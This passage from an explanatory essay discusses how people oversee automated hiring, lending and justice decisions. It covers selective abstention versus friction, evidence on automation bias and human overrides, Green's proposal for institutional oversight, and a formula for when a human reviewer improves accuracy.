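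The evidence for these changes is uneven. Researchers have tested deciding first in experiments, but the case for random bypass rests mainly on statistics, and the case for equal reasons mainly on incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, so the employer should repeat its score swap after any change to check whether the change worked.

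### Withholding uncertain predictions or slowing the reviewer down

An employer could also treat predictions differently according to how sure the software is. *Unequal Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper by Holli Sargeant, Mackenzie Jorgensen and colleagues, compares two ways of doing this. Under *selective abstention*, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the person decides alone. Under *selective friction*, the person sees the prediction with a warning about how uncertain it is, meant to slow them down. In both designs, the person sees confident predictions without a confidence figure.

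The paper measures confidence from the probability *p* that the model gives to its own prediction:

confidence = ½ log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A model that is 50 per cent sure has a confidence score of zero. The score is about 0.2 at 60 per cent and about 1.1 at 90 per cent. The organisation sets a threshold below which abstention or friction begins.

Abstention stops people from following doubtful predictions by hiding those predictions from them. Sargeant and colleagues object that it can affect some groups more than others, because models are often less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their data. Suppose a lender's model is uncertain about 10 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B, because people in B have shorter credit histories. If the model abstains in these cases, applicants from B are three times as likely to go without a prediction, wait longer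 for an answer, and depend on the views of an individual loan officer.

Under Britain's Equality Act, such a rule could be indirect discrimination. A court would ask whether the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention would probably fail the second test, partly because friction might achieve the same accuracy with less harm. If uncertainty tracked a protected characteristic closely enough, the rule might be direct discrimination, which proportionality cannot justify.

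Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that friction also has legal risks. A loan officer who sees "55 per cent sure" may take it as a warning about the applicant instead of the model. Many people misread such figures, especially under time pressure. But extra human attention can help a minority group, for example if a content moderator understands slang that the model does not. Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction because it keeps information available and may encourage caution, but their paper is a legal and conceptual analysis and does not test the two designs against each other.

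The evidence for judging first is partly evidence against friction, because friction involves showing the reviewer a prediction that can anchor her judgment. The employer could combine the two by having the recruiter record her own rating before she sees the prediction and its uncertainty.

Neither design would have helped Jonas. The software didn't detect that it had misread his dates, so its confidence in his score of 31 may be very high. Warnings on uncertain cases could even hurt him if recruiters come to assume that a score without a warning is safe. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes the risk that people will approve confident predictions without checking them, and suggests recording the confidence, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether the reviewer agreed. The employer could then audit the confident predictions separately.

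### The case against relying on reviewers

All these changes assume that more human judgement is an improvement, but long-standing evidence suggests it may not be. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts a 1943 study in which the psychologist Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 new college students. A formula used only the students' high-school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had those two figures plus further tests and an interview, yet the formula predicted slightly better. The two figures explained 31 per cent of the variation in grades but 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had given them too much weight and made no systematic use of their other information.

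Green draws a similar conclusion from recent research. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides usually make outcomes worse. Police in London overestimated how often facial recognition matches were correct by a factor of about three. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites a 2023 study with a more mixed result. A small group of decision-makers did better than the model, but most overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged people.

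Green's second criticism is that oversight policies let organisations make a faulty system seem acceptable by promising that a person will check its output, and give them someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the people operating it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility, because they had chosen to use the system.

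He finds a contradiction in the American case of *Loomis*. A Wisconsin judge had cited risk scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without them. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has helped to determine them. The hypothetical employer has the same problem. If its score swap shows an influence of zero, it is paying for a score that makes no difference, but if the influence is 58 points, it can't tell applicants that the score is only background information.

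The evidence against human judgement is less one-sided than Green suggests. Besides the study of wrong scores in Allegheny County, Lee and colleagues cite research there in which workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. Whether an override makes things worse also depends on the aim. Judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants with high risk scores, which is a mistake if a sentence should only reflect the risk of reoffending, but not if youth is itself a reason for mercy. However, the overrides in Kentucky showed that discretion needs monitoring as much as software does.

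### Evidence before deployment

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, which he calls *institutional oversight*. He does not propose removing people from the process. An agency would first consider whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, as many argue police facial recognition is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

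| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where the table says "mainly or only people", the agency may involve the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit.

If an agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it must test the combination. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring after the system goes live. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

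A private employer has no council to ask, but it could run a score swap on old applications before buying the software. *Supervising Automated Decisions* also puts this kind of gatekeeping first, because supervision cannot make up for a tool that is unfit for its purpose. Existing paperwork does not guarantee such a check. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that many employers either do not complete a data protection impact assessment before processing candidates' data or write one that lacks adequate measures against the risks.

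One weakness of Green's proposal is that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. If the evidence is inconclusive, people make the decision by default, and nobody has to show that they decide well. Sarbin's counsellors might not have passed such a test. The higher standard has some justification, because a program repeats the same mistake in every file. But an agency should test its existing process alongside the new one, or it may reject a flawed algorithm and keep a worse process.

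### When a person improves the result

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she creates. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *m* the share of its correct outputs that she changes for the worse. Review helps if:

*se* > *m*(1 − *e*)

If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, she can spoil up to 5.6 per cent of the correct outputs before her review does more harm than good. If the software is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, she can spoil about 0.5 per cent. Better software therefore needs a more careful reviewer, or one who sees only selected cases. These limits assume that all errors are equally serious. If overlooking a suitable applicant is much worse than considering an unsuitable one, review can be worthwhile even if it creates more errors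 than it corrects.

Reviewers make the most corrections when they have information the software lacks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that flags possible fraud because a misplaced comma has made an amount look enormous. Another algorithm might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A reviewer can spot the typing error or phone to ask about the address. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of student advising at Georgia State University, Lee and colleagues found that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

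Reviewers are much less useful against a fault that looks the same in every file. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a score that helps doctors choose who gets a liver transplant first. Women have a 19 per cent higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score. A doctor comparing a man and a woman with equal scores sees nothing wrong. The problem can be found only by studying many patients together, and the remedy is to correct the score.

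The employer's filter may make both kinds of mistake. If it ignores part-time experience, the employer should change the rule. Lena's reason for leaving work is harder to put into a rule, because a carer's gap, a prison sentence and a year of travel can look alike in a list of dates. Someone has to read what she wrote before the posts are filled.
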